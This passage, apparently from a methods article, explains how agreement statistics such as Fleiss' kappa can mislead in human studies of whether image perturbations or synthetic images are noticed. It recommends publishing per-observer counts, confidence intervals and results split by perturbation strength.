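Given their accuracy of 25%, this means all three specialists gave the same four answers and got three wrong. They called the synthetic image and one photograph real, and the other two photographs synthetic. The residents, who agreed least, were right most often. The specialists' result shows that observers can agree completely and still be mostly wrong, but four images are too few to infer much about other pictures from the kappas or the ranking of the groups.

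A larger test also found that observers can agree with each other without being accurate, this time on a task unrelated to tampering. In *Deep-learning analysis suggests a facial image signal associated with low muscle mass*, 14 raters sorted 51 photographs of faces into positive and negative cases. Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of Fleiss' kappa, was 0.28 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.39), so the raters shared some idea of what a positive case looked like. But their median balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.49, so the typical rater did no better than guessing.

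Observers may agree that an image's quality is good even when they can all see the perturbation. In *When Background Matters* (2026), three medical interns graded attacked medical images on several five-point scales, including one for how well the image had kept its quality. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to check the grades for consistency. Even a high kappa would show only that the interns graded alike, not that they had failed to see the perturbation.

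Agreement also depends on which question the observers answered. *DreamOn* reports that radiologists agreed less about diagnoses as the noise in the images increased. Fleiss' kappa was between 0.544 and 0.681 at the five lowest noise levels and fell to 0.464 and 0.380 at the two highest. If the radiologists had been judging whether the images contained noise, stronger noise would probably have made them agree more.

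### What to publish with a kappa

Eight counts are enough to interpret a kappa for two observers. Four are the numbers of perturbed images that both observers, only the first, only the second and neither called perturbed, and the other four are the same counts for clean images. From these, a reader can calculate each observer's sensitivity and specificity, how often each one answered "perturbed", and the covariance between their answers within each kind of image. A single table combining both kinds of image gives kappa and how often each observer answered "perturbed", but it does not show whether the answers they agreed on were correct. The observers in the opposite-cues example could have the same combined table as two guessers who happened to agree less than expected by chance.

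Kappa also needs a confidence interval. Researchers can obtain one by resampling the images many times and recalculating kappa each time. To generalise to other observers, they must also allow for variation between people, and two observers are too few to estimate it. An interval that includes zero does not prove that there is no agreement beyond chance, for the same reason that a non-significant detection score does not prove that a perturbation is imperceptible.

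In larger panels, a single Fleiss' kappa can hide one observer who sees the perturbation or one whose answers were miscoded. Publishing every observer's answer to every image, along with the correct answer and the perturbation strength, lets readers check for both. It also lets them calculate kappa separately at each strength, since pooling obvious and invisible perturbations can make agreement look more general than it is.
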